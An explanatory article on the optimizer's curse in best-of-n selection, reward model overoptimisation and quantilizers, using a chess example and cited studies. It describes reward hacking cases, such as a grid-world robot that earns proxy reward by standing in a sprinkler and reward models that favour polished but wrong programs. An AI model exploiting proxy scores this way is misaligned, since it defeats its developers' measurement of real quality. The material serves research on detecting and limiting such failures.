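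*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) provides some direct evidence that shrinking works. It studied language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, tested them on a small set of questions, and kept the best one if it beat the current version. With 16 test questions, the winner's true advantage over the average of its round was only 1% to 51% of its measured advantage, depending on the model and task. In one experiment with 16 questions, the measured advantages averaged 5.0 percentage points too high. Shrinking them by a factor estimated from the test results brought the average within 0.6 points of the truth.

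Although the posterior mean gave better estimates, keeping a version only if its posterior mean showed an improvement did no better over whole runs than keeping whichever version scored higher. However, the loop reused the same questions in every round, while the theory assumes fresh ones.

### The best-of-n identity

The chooser can use shrinking to work out how much to expect from the top-scored option, but ranks make it easier to find out how good that option really is. Each option has a quantile u, the share of the base policy's options that score below it. The calibration curve Q(u) is the average true value of options at quantile u. A single option drawn at random from the base policy is equally likely to have any quantile between 0 and 1.

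The best of n independent draws has a quantile of at most u only if all n draws do, which happens with probability u^n. The derivative, n u^(n−1), is the probability density of the winner's quantile. Averaging the calibration curve with these weights gives the expected true value under best-of-n:

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n u^(n−1) du

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove this identity, which they describe as standard. It assumes that no two draws have the same score. The formula uses only the scores' ranks, so squaring positive scores, taking their logarithms or shrinking them all by the same factor leaves V(n) unchanged. This is why Landesberg's rescaling barely affected recovery.

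As n grows, the weights concentrate on a narrower band at the top of the ranking.

| Options drawn (n) | Winner comes from the top 10% | Winner comes from the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 4 | 34% | 4% |
| 16 | 81% | 15% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 47% |
| 256 | almost 100% | 92% |

At n = 64, 47% of selections (1 − 0.99^64) come from the top 1% of the evaluator's scores, but such options make up only about 1% of the data in an ordinary test of the evaluator. A fault confined to the top 0.1% of scores would affect 0.4% of selections at n = 4 and 63% at n = 1,000. Gui and colleagues point out that a test on a limited pool of options cannot rule out faults that would appear only with a larger n.

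The eight-move position can be put through the same calculation. Suppose the base policy draws moves A to H with equal probability, and the same move can come up twice. Each move then takes up an eighth of the ranking, with G at the bottom and H at the top. The calibration curve climbs from −4.0 for G to +0.6 for A, then drops to −1.5 for H. The expected value of the selected move is

| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
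|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V(n), in pawns | −1.26 | −0.57 | −0.42 | −0.44 | −0.80 | −1.25 | −1.50 |

With two or three draws, H usually does not come up, and the evaluator helps by rejecting the bad moves it scores correctly. With sixteen draws, H comes up 88% of the time, and almost all of the gain is lost.

### The value of one more sample

An extra draw changes the result only if it scores higher than all the earlier ones. After n draws the chance of this is 1/(n + 1), so the 17th draw replaces the leader about 6% of the time. When it does, the change in value is the difference in Q between the old leader's quantile and the new one's. The old leader is below a given level u with probability u^n, and the new draw is above it with probability 1 − u. Adding up the changes in Q across all levels gives

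V(n + 1) − V(n) = ∫₀¹ u^n (1 − u) dQ(u)

The weight u^n (1 − u) is largest at u = n/(n + 1), so the value of the 65th draw depends mostly on whether the calibration curve is still rising around the top 1.5% of scores. If Q rises linearly by one pawn from the bottom of the ranking to the top, the second draw adds 0.17 pawns and the 17th adds 0.003.

Since the weights are never negative, more draws can reduce the expected value only if Q falls somewhere. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V(n) also has a single peak, and Gui and colleagues prove that it is safe to stop at the first draw whose expected gain is zero or less. In the eight-move position, that is the fourth draw.

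### The Gaussian case

When scores and true values follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ, the rule from the previous section makes the calibration curve Q(u) = ρ z(u), in standard deviations from the pool's average. Here z(u) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share u of the curve below it. Putting this into the identity gives

V(n) = ρ κ_n

where κ_n is the average of the highest of n draws from a standard bell curve. Hu and Tang give κ_n as about 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for sixteen.

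With 16 candidates and a correlation of 0.5 between scores and true values, the winner's score averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean score, while its true value averages 0.88 standard deviations above the mean value. Someone who took the score at face value would expect twice the improvement they get on average.

The gap can be even larger on the evaluator's raw scale. If each score is the true value plus an independent error, a correlation of 0.5 means the scores are spread twice as widely as the values. The winner's score is then 3.53 value standard deviations above the average, and 2.65 of those are error. Multiplying 3.53 by the shrinkage weight of 0.5², or 0.25, gives 0.88, the part that comes from true value.

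So three quarters of the winner's apparent lead is error, but selection is still far better than a random draw, which would average zero. About one winner in six is worse than the average candidate, but the others more than compensate. Adding candidates continues to help, though slowly. With 100 candidates, the winner's true value averages 1.25 standard deviations above the pool's mean. The overestimation here grows alongside the real improvement, so the optimizer's curse does not by itself show that selection is harmful.

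Selection may still do worse than another way of choosing. A player whose own judgement correlates with true value at 0.6 would get 1.06 standard deviations from the same 16 candidates, and would do worse by deferring to the evaluator. Selection can do worse even more easily when the alternative is to keep something that already works well. In Hu and Tang's experiments, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites after the first round were real improvements on the current instructions. Suppose a rewrite makes performance worse by one standard deviation of the measurement error. The loop will still keep it about 16% of the time and record it as an improvement, with a measurement that is on average 1.53 standard deviations too high.

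The Gaussian case is also favourable because the calibration curve keeps rising up to the highest scores. The curve can turn down when errors are occasionally enormous, or larger for bad options than for good ones. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used a reward model to choose among a small Llama model's answers to school maths problems. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates, whereas under the Gaussian formula it would have kept rising.

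### Maximisation bias in Q-learning

In all these examples, an overestimate affects one decision and goes no further. In Q-learning it can spread. Q-learning is a method by which a program learns from experience how good each action is in each situation (the Q in its name is unrelated to the calibration curve). After each action, the program moves its estimate towards a target:

target = reward + γ × the highest estimated value among the next actions

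Here γ discounts future rewards. The highest estimate tends to be too high even when each estimate is unbiased, so the target does too. The program then uses the inflated estimate to calculate targets for earlier actions. Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz described this problem in 1993, and researchers now call it maximisation bias.

Suppose there are four actions at every step, all worth 0, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. Without discounting, the last target is 1.03 too high on average. If the estimates one step earlier absorb that bias and have fresh errors of the same size, their highest value is 2.06 too high on average, and one step before that it is 3.09 too high. Real programs average over many updates, which reduces the errors, so the bias should build up more slowly. The bias distorts the program's choices when it inflates some actions more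 than others, which happens when some actions lead to situations with more options or noisier estimates.

Hado van Hasselt's remedy, Double Q-learning, keeps two sets of estimates learned from different experience. It picks the next action with one set and takes that action's value from the other. An error that helped an action win in the first set is then no more likely than usual to appear in the second. The second set's value is right on average for the chosen action, but that action may not be the best one, so the target can now be too low. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* reports that van Hasselt found faster learning with this method than with ordinary Q-learning. The method works only to the extent that the two sets have different errors. Two chess evaluators trained on similar games, for example, might both overrate H.

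## When the top-scored option is worse than an unaided choice

The optimizer's curse inflates expectations of the top-scored option, but picking that option makes the choice worse only under further conditions. The evaluator may replace a chooser that was already better than it. Its errors may occasionally be enormous, or may be larger on poor options than on good ones. It may also have a blind spot, a kind of poor option that it consistently overrates.

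### Replacing a better chooser

This harm can occur even when the evaluator's errors are ordinary. The Gaussian evaluator from the previous section produces scores that have a correlation of 0.5 with true value. Its top-scored option out of 16 averages 0.88 standard deviations above the mean of the pool, which is the full range of options the base policy might propose. If the base policy's first preference averages 1.2 standard deviations above that mean, selection still beats a random draw but does 0.32 worse than leaving the base policy alone. Breaking even would require a correlation of 0.68 with 16 candidates, or about 75 candidates with the correlation still at 0.5.

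It is unclear how common this loss is in practice. Laidlaw and colleagues, Gui and colleagues, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* compare selection or training with the base policy's average or with a milder amount of optimisation, and neither comparison would detect the loss. Developers could check for it by having the reference engine score both the selected option and the base policy's first preference.

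### Occasional enormous errors

Suppose half the moves in a position are worth one pawn and the other half are worth nothing. The evaluator's errors have a standard deviation of one pawn and don't depend on which kind of move it is scoring. A score of s then comes either from a good move with an error of s − 1 or from a bad move with an error of s. If p is the probability density of the errors, the odds that the move is good are

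odds = p(s − 1) / p(s)

The answer depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. The table gives the probability that a move is good under three error distributions with the same standard deviation. The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak and tails that shrink by a constant factor with each extra pawn of error. Student's t looks like a bell curve in the middle but has heavier tails, which get heavier with fewer "degrees of freedom".

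| Score | Gaussian errors | Laplace errors | Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 82% | 80% | 86% |
| +4 | 97% | 80% | 74% |
| +10 | 99.99% | 80% | 60% |
| +100 | almost 100% | 80% | 51% |

With Gaussian errors, an error of ten pawns is about 13,000 times rarer than an error of nine, so a score of +10 almost certainly belongs to a good move. With Laplace errors, each extra pawn makes an error about four times rarer, however large the error already is, so scores above +1 add no information about the move. With Student's t errors, an error of 100 pawns is nearly as common as an error of 99, so a score of +100 shows that the evaluator made a huge error but gives almost no information about whether the move is good.

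The winning score rises as the number of candidates grows, so the winner moves to lower rows of the table. Gui and colleagues prove the general result for bounded true values and errors independent of them. Under Gaussian errors, the winner's average true value keeps rising towards the best value in the pool. Under Laplace errors, it levels off at a weighted average of the pool, where an option of value v has weight e^(v/b) and b is the error scale. Under heavy-tailed errors, it returns to the pool mean, so selection ends up no better than a random draw.

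They also simulated selection from up to 512 candidates, with correlations between scores and values ranging from 0.5 to 0.95. Gaussian errors never caused the winner's average true value to decline as candidates were added, and Laplace errors caused no decline distinguishable from chance. With Student's t errors with 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom, the average peaked and then fell at every correlation. At 2.5 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.5, it peaked at 12 candidates and had fallen by 0.50 standard deviations at 512. Raising the correlation to 0.95 moved the peak to 32 candidates and reduced the fall to 0.30 standard deviations.

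The true value of the top-scored option can return to the pool mean extremely slowly. When errors follow a Student's t distribution with ν degrees of freedom, the gain over a random draw eventually shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/ν), where n is the number of candidates. Halving the gain then takes 8 times as many candidates when ν is 3, and about a billion times as many when ν is 30. In the simulation with ν = 30, true value was still rising at 512 candidates. Anyone using a realistic number of candidates could treat those errors as Gaussian.

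Even if only a small fraction of scores have heavy-tailed errors, the expected value of the top-scored option also falls back to the pool mean as the number of candidates grows. Suppose one score in 10,000 has such an error and the rest have Gaussian errors. With 100 candidates, the chance that any of them is affected is 1%, so the expected result changes by at most 1% of the range of values. The problem would hardly show up in a test of that size, but in a large enough search these errors would determine which option is selected.

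Heavy-tailed errors alone cannot make selection worse than a random draw if the errors are independent of true value. If one candidate improves while its error and all the other candidates stay the same, its score rises, so its chance of winning cannot fall. Good options therefore win at least as often as poor ones, and the winner is on average at least as good as a random draw. Heavy tails hurt people who had a better alternative than a random draw, such as a sensible first preference or selection from fewer candidates.

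The theorem also depends on true value being bounded. If options can be extraordinarily good, an extreme score may be accurate. When Gui and colleagues drew true values from a bell curve instead of a bounded range, 17 of the 54 simulated settings showed a decline, down from 24.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses heavy-tailed errors in language model training. Developers often penalise a model during training for its KL divergence, a measure of how far its behaviour has moved from the base policy's. According to the paper's subtitle, this penalty does not mitigate the problem of heavy-tailed errors. Results can also decline under best-of-n while KL divergence is small. Best-of-n's divergence from the base policy is only log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.2 for 512 candidates, and all the declines in the simulations happened within that distance.

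### Larger errors on poor moves

Choosing the top-scored move can be worse than choosing at random if the evaluator is less reliable on poor moves than on good ones, even when its errors are Gaussian. In the same position, half the moves are worth a pawn and half are worth nothing. If the errors have a standard deviation of one pawn on the good moves and two on the bad ones, a score of +4 is three standard deviations too high for a good move but only two for a bad one. A move with that score then has a 14% chance of being good, compared with 97% when the standard deviation was one pawn for both.

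| Candidates (n) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the selected move is good | 50% | 59% | 58% | 40% | 16% |

With two or four candidates, the good moves' one-pawn advantage is enough for selection to help. With 16, the top-scored move usually has a score that mostly bad moves reach, because only the evaluator's errors on bad moves are large enough. The evaluator is unbiased on both kinds of move, so testing its average error on good and bad moves separately would not reveal the problem.

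Gui and colleagues prove that, as the number of options n grows, the true value of the top-scored option approaches the value at which the errors vary most. This happens because the log of the Gaussian density at score s contains the term −s²/(2σ(v)²), where σ(v) is the standard deviation of the errors for an option of value v. This term grows in magnitude with the square of the score, while the direct effect of v grows only in proportion to s. At a high enough score, a difference in the spread of errors therefore outweighs any difference in value.

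In their simulation of this case, errors on the worst options were about seven times as spread out as errors on the best. At a correlation of 0.5, the true value of the top-scored option peaked with 4 candidates and then fell by 1.94 standard deviations. No option in the pool was more than 1.73 standard deviations above the mean, so the fall left the top-scored option below the mean, worse than a random draw would be on average. At a correlation of 0.8, the evaluator had a rank accuracy of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance, yet true value fell by 0.60 standard deviations after peaking at 32 candidates. At correlations of 0.9 and above, true value did not decline up to 512 candidates. When the researchers instead made errors largest on the best options, true value was highest at 512 candidates for all six correlations.

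The harm depends on the errors being larger on poor options. In another simulation, the errors were equally large on very good and very poor options, and selection kept improving because the very good options still had higher values. An evaluator trained mostly on sensible play might make larger errors on poor moves, since its training data would contain few of them. This is a guess, and Ruoss and colleagues avoided the problem in principle by training their chess network on every legal move in each position.

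### Blind spots

The errors so far have been random. An evaluator can also overrate the same kind of poor option every time, as with move H in the eight-move position. Averaging repeated scores would not help, because each score would contain the same error.

Even if the base policy rarely proposes such options, they can cancel the gain from choosing the top-scored one. Suppose they are two standard deviations worse than the average of the other options and always get the top score. Among the other options, scores and values follow the Gaussian case with a correlation of 0.5. With 16 candidates, the blind spot cancels the gain over a random draw if it affects a little over 2% of the base policy's proposals. With 64 candidates, about 0.7% is enough. The evaluator still ranks the other options as well as before, and it is still worth using when there are few candidates.

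A blind spot pulls the average value of the selected option towards that of the overrated options, which may be much lower than the pool mean. Independent heavy-tailed errors instead bring it back to the pool mean.

In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' test cases, the proxy reward has a deliberately simple blind spot. A robot in a small grid world earns true reward for keeping tomatoes watered, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. A policy trained on the proxy earned a true reward of 2.35, compared with 5.86 for the base policy.

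Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, argue that over-optimistic rewards account for most of the examples in a well-known collection of reward hacking cases. They therefore designed their repair method to favour lowering the reward for behaviour that people disliked over raising it for behaviour that they preferred. They study reward functions that people wrote by hand, and point out that correcting the reward for only a few actions may be enough to restore the best behaviour. Learned evaluators may not be so easy to repair, because their faults may be harder to isolate than a misplaced bonus in a hand-written reward function.

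### Laidlaw's definition of reward hacking

Researchers use "reward hacking" for several kinds of decline. Laidlaw and colleagues reserve it for cases where a policy optimised for a proxy that is positively correlated with true reward gets less true reward than the base policy. They call a proxy hackable if this happens with a policy that is optimal for the proxy.

The correlation requirement excludes scores that nobody would consider reasonable proxies, such as the negative of the true reward. Maximising that score gives terrible results, but there was no useful relationship for optimisation to break. To count as hacking, the optimised policy must also do worse than the base policy, so a disappointing improvement doesn't qualify.

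*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser definition, which counts any fall in true reward past a peak, as long as the proxy score and the distance from the base policy keep increasing. In the eight-move position, selection is worth −0.42 pawns on average with three draws and −1.25 with sixteen. Because −1.25 is still just above the −1.26 of a single draw, this fall is reward hacking under Khalaf and colleagues' definition but not under Laidlaw and colleagues'. Neither definition covers a case where selection beats a random draw and improves with more draws, but the player would have done better by ignoring the evaluator.

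### A lower bound on true improvement

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove how much true reward a policy is guaranteed to gain, or at most to lose, given the proxy's correlation and how far the policy has moved from the base policy. They measure that distance by the chi-squared divergence. If b(a) is the base policy's probability of choosing option a and π(a) is the new policy's, then

χ² = Σ [π(a) − b(a)]² / b(a)

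This is large when the new policy often chooses options the base policy rarely proposes. In a task with many steps, each probability is the probability of reaching a given situation and taking a given action there.

The proof starts by putting scores and values on a common scale. Let z_s and z_v be an option's score and true value, each measured in standard deviations from its average under the base policy. If r is their correlation, define the part of the score that true value doesn't account for as

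d = z_s − r z_v

Under the base policy, d averages zero and has variance 1 + r² − 2r², or 1 − r². Its average under the new policy is therefore

Σ [π(a) − b(a)] d(a)

Each term is the product of √b(a) d(a) and [π(a) − b(a)] / √b(a). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the square root of the product of the two sums of squares. Here the sums of squares are 1 − r² and χ², so the average of d under the new policy is at most √((1 − r²)χ²).

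By the definition of d, that average is also the policy's gain in score minus r times its gain in true value, both in standard deviations. Rearranging gives

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [score gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

The result holds only if every option the new policy could choose is one the base policy could also choose. Laidlaw and colleagues show that, for a given χ², the largest value the bound can take gets smaller as the correlation r weakens, even though the bound divides by r.

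In the eight-move position, a uniform random draw picks H one time in eight, while selection from the full list always picks it, so χ² is 7. H's score is 1.06 standard deviations above the average, and the correlation r is 0.89. The bound limits the loss to 0.26 pawns, close to the actual loss of 0.24. So even at this correlation, the summary figures could not have ruled out harm.

For best-of-n with no tied scores, the divergence works out as

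χ² = (n − 1)² / (2n − 1)

This grows roughly in proportion to n, while the winner's score in the Gaussian case grows much more slowly. With 16 candidates and a correlation of 0.9, the bound guarantees a true gain of 0.66 standard deviations, and the Gaussian formula gives 1.59. With 64 candidates at the same correlation, the bound is −0.10, so it no longer guarantees a gain. With 16 candidates and a correlation of 0.5, the bound is −1.13, although the Gaussian evaluator gains 0.88. The bound covers the worst arrangement of errors consistent with the correlation, and the errors are often far from that worst case.

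Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for any correlation between 0 and 1, there are cases where a better policy exists but the bound can't rise above zero, so they rely on experiments to show that the bound is useful. In all five of their test environments, optimising the proxy without restraint led to lower true reward than the base policy's. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, where the proxy prioritised saving money on insulin, true reward fell from −72.6 thousand to −599 thousand. With a language model, it fell from 16.37 to 9.16, as judged by a larger reward model. With the best of the penalty strengths they tried, penalising the chi-squared divergence raised true reward above the base policy's in both cases, to −47.6 thousand and 16.94.

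### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured the decline systematically in language models. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so researchers at OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences. They then used each smaller model either to pick the best of n answers or to train a language model by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

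The gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curve for best-of-n was close to

gold score = d(α − βd)

and the curve for reinforcement learning was close to

gold score = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and the starting policy's average score is set to zero. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely improved on chance.

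Selection can do worse than its peak and still beat a random draw. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting point at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If a reward model gave its best results with 19 answers, selection would stay better than a random draw until about 8,100 answers. Selecting from 100 answers would lose part of the possible gain but still be better than choosing at random.

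The curves rule out the most benign explanation of the errors, in which true quality and independent errors both follow bell curves, because the gold score would then rise forever. The researchers concluded that either the errors must have a different distribution or another form of Goodhart's law was involved. The experiment couldn't show which, and its gold standard was another model of the same family rather than a person.

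True reward may change direction more than once as n grows. Gui and colleagues prove that V(n) can't change direction more often than the calibration curve does, so it could do so several times if that curve does. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that allows at most one turning point, so true reward could only rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. As stated, the theorem is too general because it covers any bounded true reward.

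The average value of the top-scored option can fall as the number of candidates grows, then rise again. Suppose an option is worth 1 if its score is between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 1%, and 0 otherwise. A random option is worth 0.41 on average, while the top-scored option is worth 0.63 with 3 candidates, 0.29 with 25, and 0.95 with 300. A developer who saw the decline from 3 to 25 and assumed it would continue would be wrong, although stopping at 3 would still be sensible if 300 candidates were too expensive.

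### Tail failures in 65 pairings

Gui and colleagues looked for these declines in existing data on 65 pairings of 13 learned reward models with five tasks. The tasks covered mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, following instructions and programming. Each prompt had 32 answers from one of four language models released in 2024. For each pairing, the researchers compared the share of correct answers among the four highest-scored answers to the share among all 32.

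The top four were worse than average in six of the 65 pairings, all on MBPP+, a set of short Python programming problems. The table shows the difference in percentage points, the number of candidates at which selection worked best, and how far accuracy fell from that peak when the reward model chose from all 32.

| Reward model | Rank accuracy | Top four compared with all | Best n | Fall by n = 32 |
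|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 0.54 | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.51 | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Starling-7B | 0.39 | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 0.46 | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.45 | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Nemotron-340B | 0.48 | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |

Where the best n is 1, a randomly chosen program was more likely to be correct than a selected one, so selection did harm in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense. Of the models in the table, only Eurus had accuracy that rose and then fell by a statistically clear amount as n grew. The evidence for Skywork-Llama-8B and InternLM2-1.8B is weaker, because the benefit of using fewer candidates was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

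These reward models ranked programs poorly overall. Four had a rank accuracy below 0.5, which is worse than chance, and the other two were barely above 0.5. They are therefore not examples of an evaluator that agrees well on average and fails only on its top-scored options.

The failures also depended on which model had generated the programs. The four programs that Eurus scored highest were correct 13.0 points more often than average when a Llama model had generated them, but 12.7 points less often when Claude 3 Haiku had. For every other reward model in the table, the top-scored programs were also better than average with some generating models and worse with others. A reward model's result with one generating model may therefore be a poor guide to how it will perform with another.

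The incorrect programs that scored highest tended to look more polished than other incorrect programs. They were about 13% longer, more often free of syntax errors, and more likely to define the required function and describe what it did, but less likely to include examples or checks. The reward models may have scored these programs highly because they were well presented, but the researchers did not test whether changing the presentation changed the scores.

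In a controlled experiment in mathematics, a Qwen model wrote 256 answers to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500, and several reward models scored the same answers with and without the question. With the question, no reward model showed a statistically clear decline in the accuracy of its chosen answers as the number of candidates grew. Without it, the accuracy of answers chosen by the reward model Tulu-3 8B peaked at 4 candidates and had fallen by 6.0 percentage points at 256 (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8). The 1% of answers it scored highest were correct 3.1 points less often than average.

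The unfamiliar format may have contributed more to this failure than the missing question did. The researchers had removed the question and also presented the answer as if it were the user's message. When they restored the usual format and replaced the question with a note that it was missing, the fall was only 0.8 points and could have been chance. Attaching the wrong question to each answer didn't produce a clear decline either. The original failure was the only clear decline among the 16 original combinations of task, reward model and format.

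Failures at the top of the ranking were rare in these data, and a standard measure of quality would have identified most of them. Gui and colleagues split each pairing's data in two and used one half to predict whether choosing from fewer candidates would help in the other. It clearly helped in 9 of 130 cases. The accuracy of the top four predicted those cases with an AUC of 0.983 and ordinary rank accuracy with an AUC of 0.972, a difference that could easily be chance. The spread of the highest scores, which uses no information about which answers were correct, predicted them poorly (AUC 0.355).

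These results are good evidence that reward models with decent average performance don't commonly become harmful when choosing from a few dozen answers. The evidence doesn't extend to much larger searches. With 32 answers per prompt, a fault in the top 0.1% of scores would affect only about 3% of selections, so these data would be unlikely to reveal it. The simulated evaluator with a rank accuracy of 0.83 shows that an evaluator can perform well on average and still be harmful at its highest scores, but none of the 65 real pairings clearly showed this combination.

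## How a filter limits the damage

In the eight-move position, selecting the top-scored move means playing H. A filter accepts A, B, C and H, and the differences between their scores no longer matter. If the evaluator overrated H by 20 pawns instead of 2.3, a random choice among the accepted moves would still pick H one time in four, and a player who intended to play B would still play it.

The filter loses some value by ignoring the evaluator's correct ranking of A, B and C. If the evaluator also scored H correctly, selection would play A for +0.6, while a random choice among A, B and C would average +0.47.

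### The 1/q bound

Let b(a) be the probability that the base policy proposes option a. A filter accepts a share q of these proposals. A random choice among the accepted options, in proportion to b, picks each of them with probability

π(a) = b(a) / q

and never picks a rejected one. No option therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy, which in the eight-move position means at most twice as likely.

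The same limit applies to costs. Let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Since π(a) is at most b(a)/q for every option,

Σ π(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ b(a) c(a)

The filter's expected damage is at most 1/q times the base policy's. This bound holds however bad the evaluator is, even if nobody knows which options cause the damage.

A move's overrating is the amount by which its score exceeds its true value, with underrated moves counted as zero. A move drawn uniformly at random from the eight has an average overrating of 0.325 pawns, nearly all of it from H. The moves the filter accepts have an average overrating of 0.575 pawns, within the bound of 0.65, whereas the move chosen by selection is overrated by 2.3. The accepted moves have an average score of +0.50. That score, the pass rate and the 0.325 are enough to show that the accepted moves are worth at least −0.15 on average. Their true average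 is −0.03.

The bound is much looser for losses that the evaluator detects, because it doesn't account for what the evaluator gets right. A uniform random draw has an average regret of 1.86 pawns, so the bound on the filter's regret is 3.73. The filter's actual regret is 0.63, because it rejects D, E, F and G.

The pass rate q also has to be the one for the position in question. A threshold of zero accepts half the moves here, but in a nearly lost position it might accept only one in thirty, which could make that move thirty times as likely to be chosen as before.

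### Quantilizers

This argument comes from Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who called her decision rule a quantilizer. A q-quantilizer sorts the base policy's options by score, keeps the top share q, and draws one of them at random. It is a filter with a fixed pass rate and a variable threshold. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times the base policy's if it draws from the top 10%, and at most 100 times if it draws from the top 1%.

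MIRI gives the example of a program whose only goal is to make money on the stock market, even if it causes a crash. The score leaves out the harm from a crash. If the base policy reflects how people ordinarily trade, it will seldom propose trades that cause a crash, and the bound keeps such trades fairly rare.

MIRI describes quantilization as a formal version of satisficing, which means settling for any option that is good enough. A standard objection to satisficing is that a program could satisfice by building a second program that maximises. A quantilizer is unlikely to build such a program if the base policy hardly ever proposes doing so.

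Fixing the pass rate exactly requires a rule for options at the threshold. The definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives each option above the threshold a probability of b(a)/q and divides the remaining probability among the options at the threshold in proportion to their base probabilities. With q at 0.3 in the eight-move position, H and A each get 42% and B gets 17%.

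Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher average score. If a rule makes some option more than 1/q times as likely as the base policy does, and all the harm comes from that option, the rule's expected harm exceeds the bound. So every rule with the guarantee must keep each option within the 1/q limit. A quantilizer achieves the highest average score possible within that limit because it gives the top-scored options as much probability as the limit allows.

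*When to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post that restates these results, adds that losses have no limit if a rule can choose something the base policy never proposes. It also notes that rules that subtract a penalty for improbable options and then pick the highest-scoring option have no guarantee when the range of options is continuous, because they still put all their probability on a single option.

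### When the guarantee holds

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out which assumptions the guarantee requires. Carey splits true performance into an explicit reward, which is the score, and an implicit reward for everything the score leaves out. Human demonstrations serve as the base policy, and their implicit reward averages no less than −k. If the implicit reward is never positive, then

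average true performance ≥ average score − k/q

and no other rule has a better guarantee. The −0.15 pawns above came from this formula, with k = 0.325. If options can be better than their scores by up to some amount c, the guarantee still holds but falls by a further c(1 − q)/q.

The guarantee disappears if options can be better than their scores without limit. Suppose half of the options have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100. The two cancel out under the base policy, but a filter with q at one half might accept exactly the harmful half. Carey proves that when hidden rewards have no limit in either direction, only imitating the base policy offers any guarantee. When hidden losses have a limit but hidden gains do not, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or ordinary maximisation. MIRI also warns that quantilizers do badly if ordinary actions tend to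 have very high or very low expected utility.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a hopping robot earned its score by leaning forward, and a program that maximised this score made the robot lean until it fell over. The other tasks were driving a car out of a valley and playing video pinball. Carey trained some networks to imitate all the human demonstrations and others, which acted as the quantilizers, to imitate only the highest-scoring ones.

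The quantilizers had better true performance than the maximisers in all three tasks. In the hopping task, a quantilizer that used the top 1% of demonstrations clearly beat plain imitation, but those that used larger shares barely improved on it. In the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The networks only approximated true quantilizers, which may partly explain the weaker results against imitation. Only the pinball task satisfied the conditions for the guarantee. The experiments are decent evidence that quantilizing is better than maximising a bad score, but weak evidence that it improves on the base policy.

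### The base policy

The bound is useful only if the base policy rarely makes disastrous choices. If the base policy makes one in a hundred decisions, a filter with a 10% pass rate might make one in ten. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilization to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, and then raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. Choosing uniformly among legal chess moves, for example, is a poor base policy because many of those moves are blunders.

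A base policy can also be safe but weak. The 1/q limit applies to good options too, so if the base policy finds an excellent move 1% of the time, adding a filter with a 20% pass rate means the move is played at most 5% of the time. Choosing the top-scored of 1,000 draws would almost always select it, provided the evaluator gave it the top score. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects weaker optimisation as a safety measure on similar grounds. It argues that limiting optimisation restricts an agent's planning and execution in general, and that the lost performance would probably outweigh the benefit. That seems right for tasks where good options are rare, but less convincing where the base policy is already competent and the main worry is an occasional disaster.

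The bound also assumes that the base policy stays the same once the filter is in use. A commenter on *When to use quantilization* compared filters to pass/fail grading. All teachers have a reason to teach to the test if schools pay them more for every extra point their students score, but if pay depends only on reaching a threshold, good teachers who expect to reach it anyway can teach properly. The reply was that teachers choose how to behave, so they might all exploit the test as far as they can, and nothing guarantees that faked performance stays limited.

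The bound covers one decision at a time. If the harm from several decisions adds up, the total also stays within 1/q times the base policy's. But some harm may arise only from a particular combination of choices. With a pass rate of one eighth, filtering each choice separately can make a harmful pair of choices 64 times as likely, compared with 8 times when the program filters whole pairs. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations where ordinary quantilizers perform poorly.

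### An exploit with a probability of 0.1%

Suppose an exploit makes up 0.1% of the base policy's proposals and always gets the highest score. Best-of-n picks it whenever it appears among the n draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^n. If a filter passes 20% of proposals, the exploit makes up 0.1/20, or 0.5%, of those that pass.

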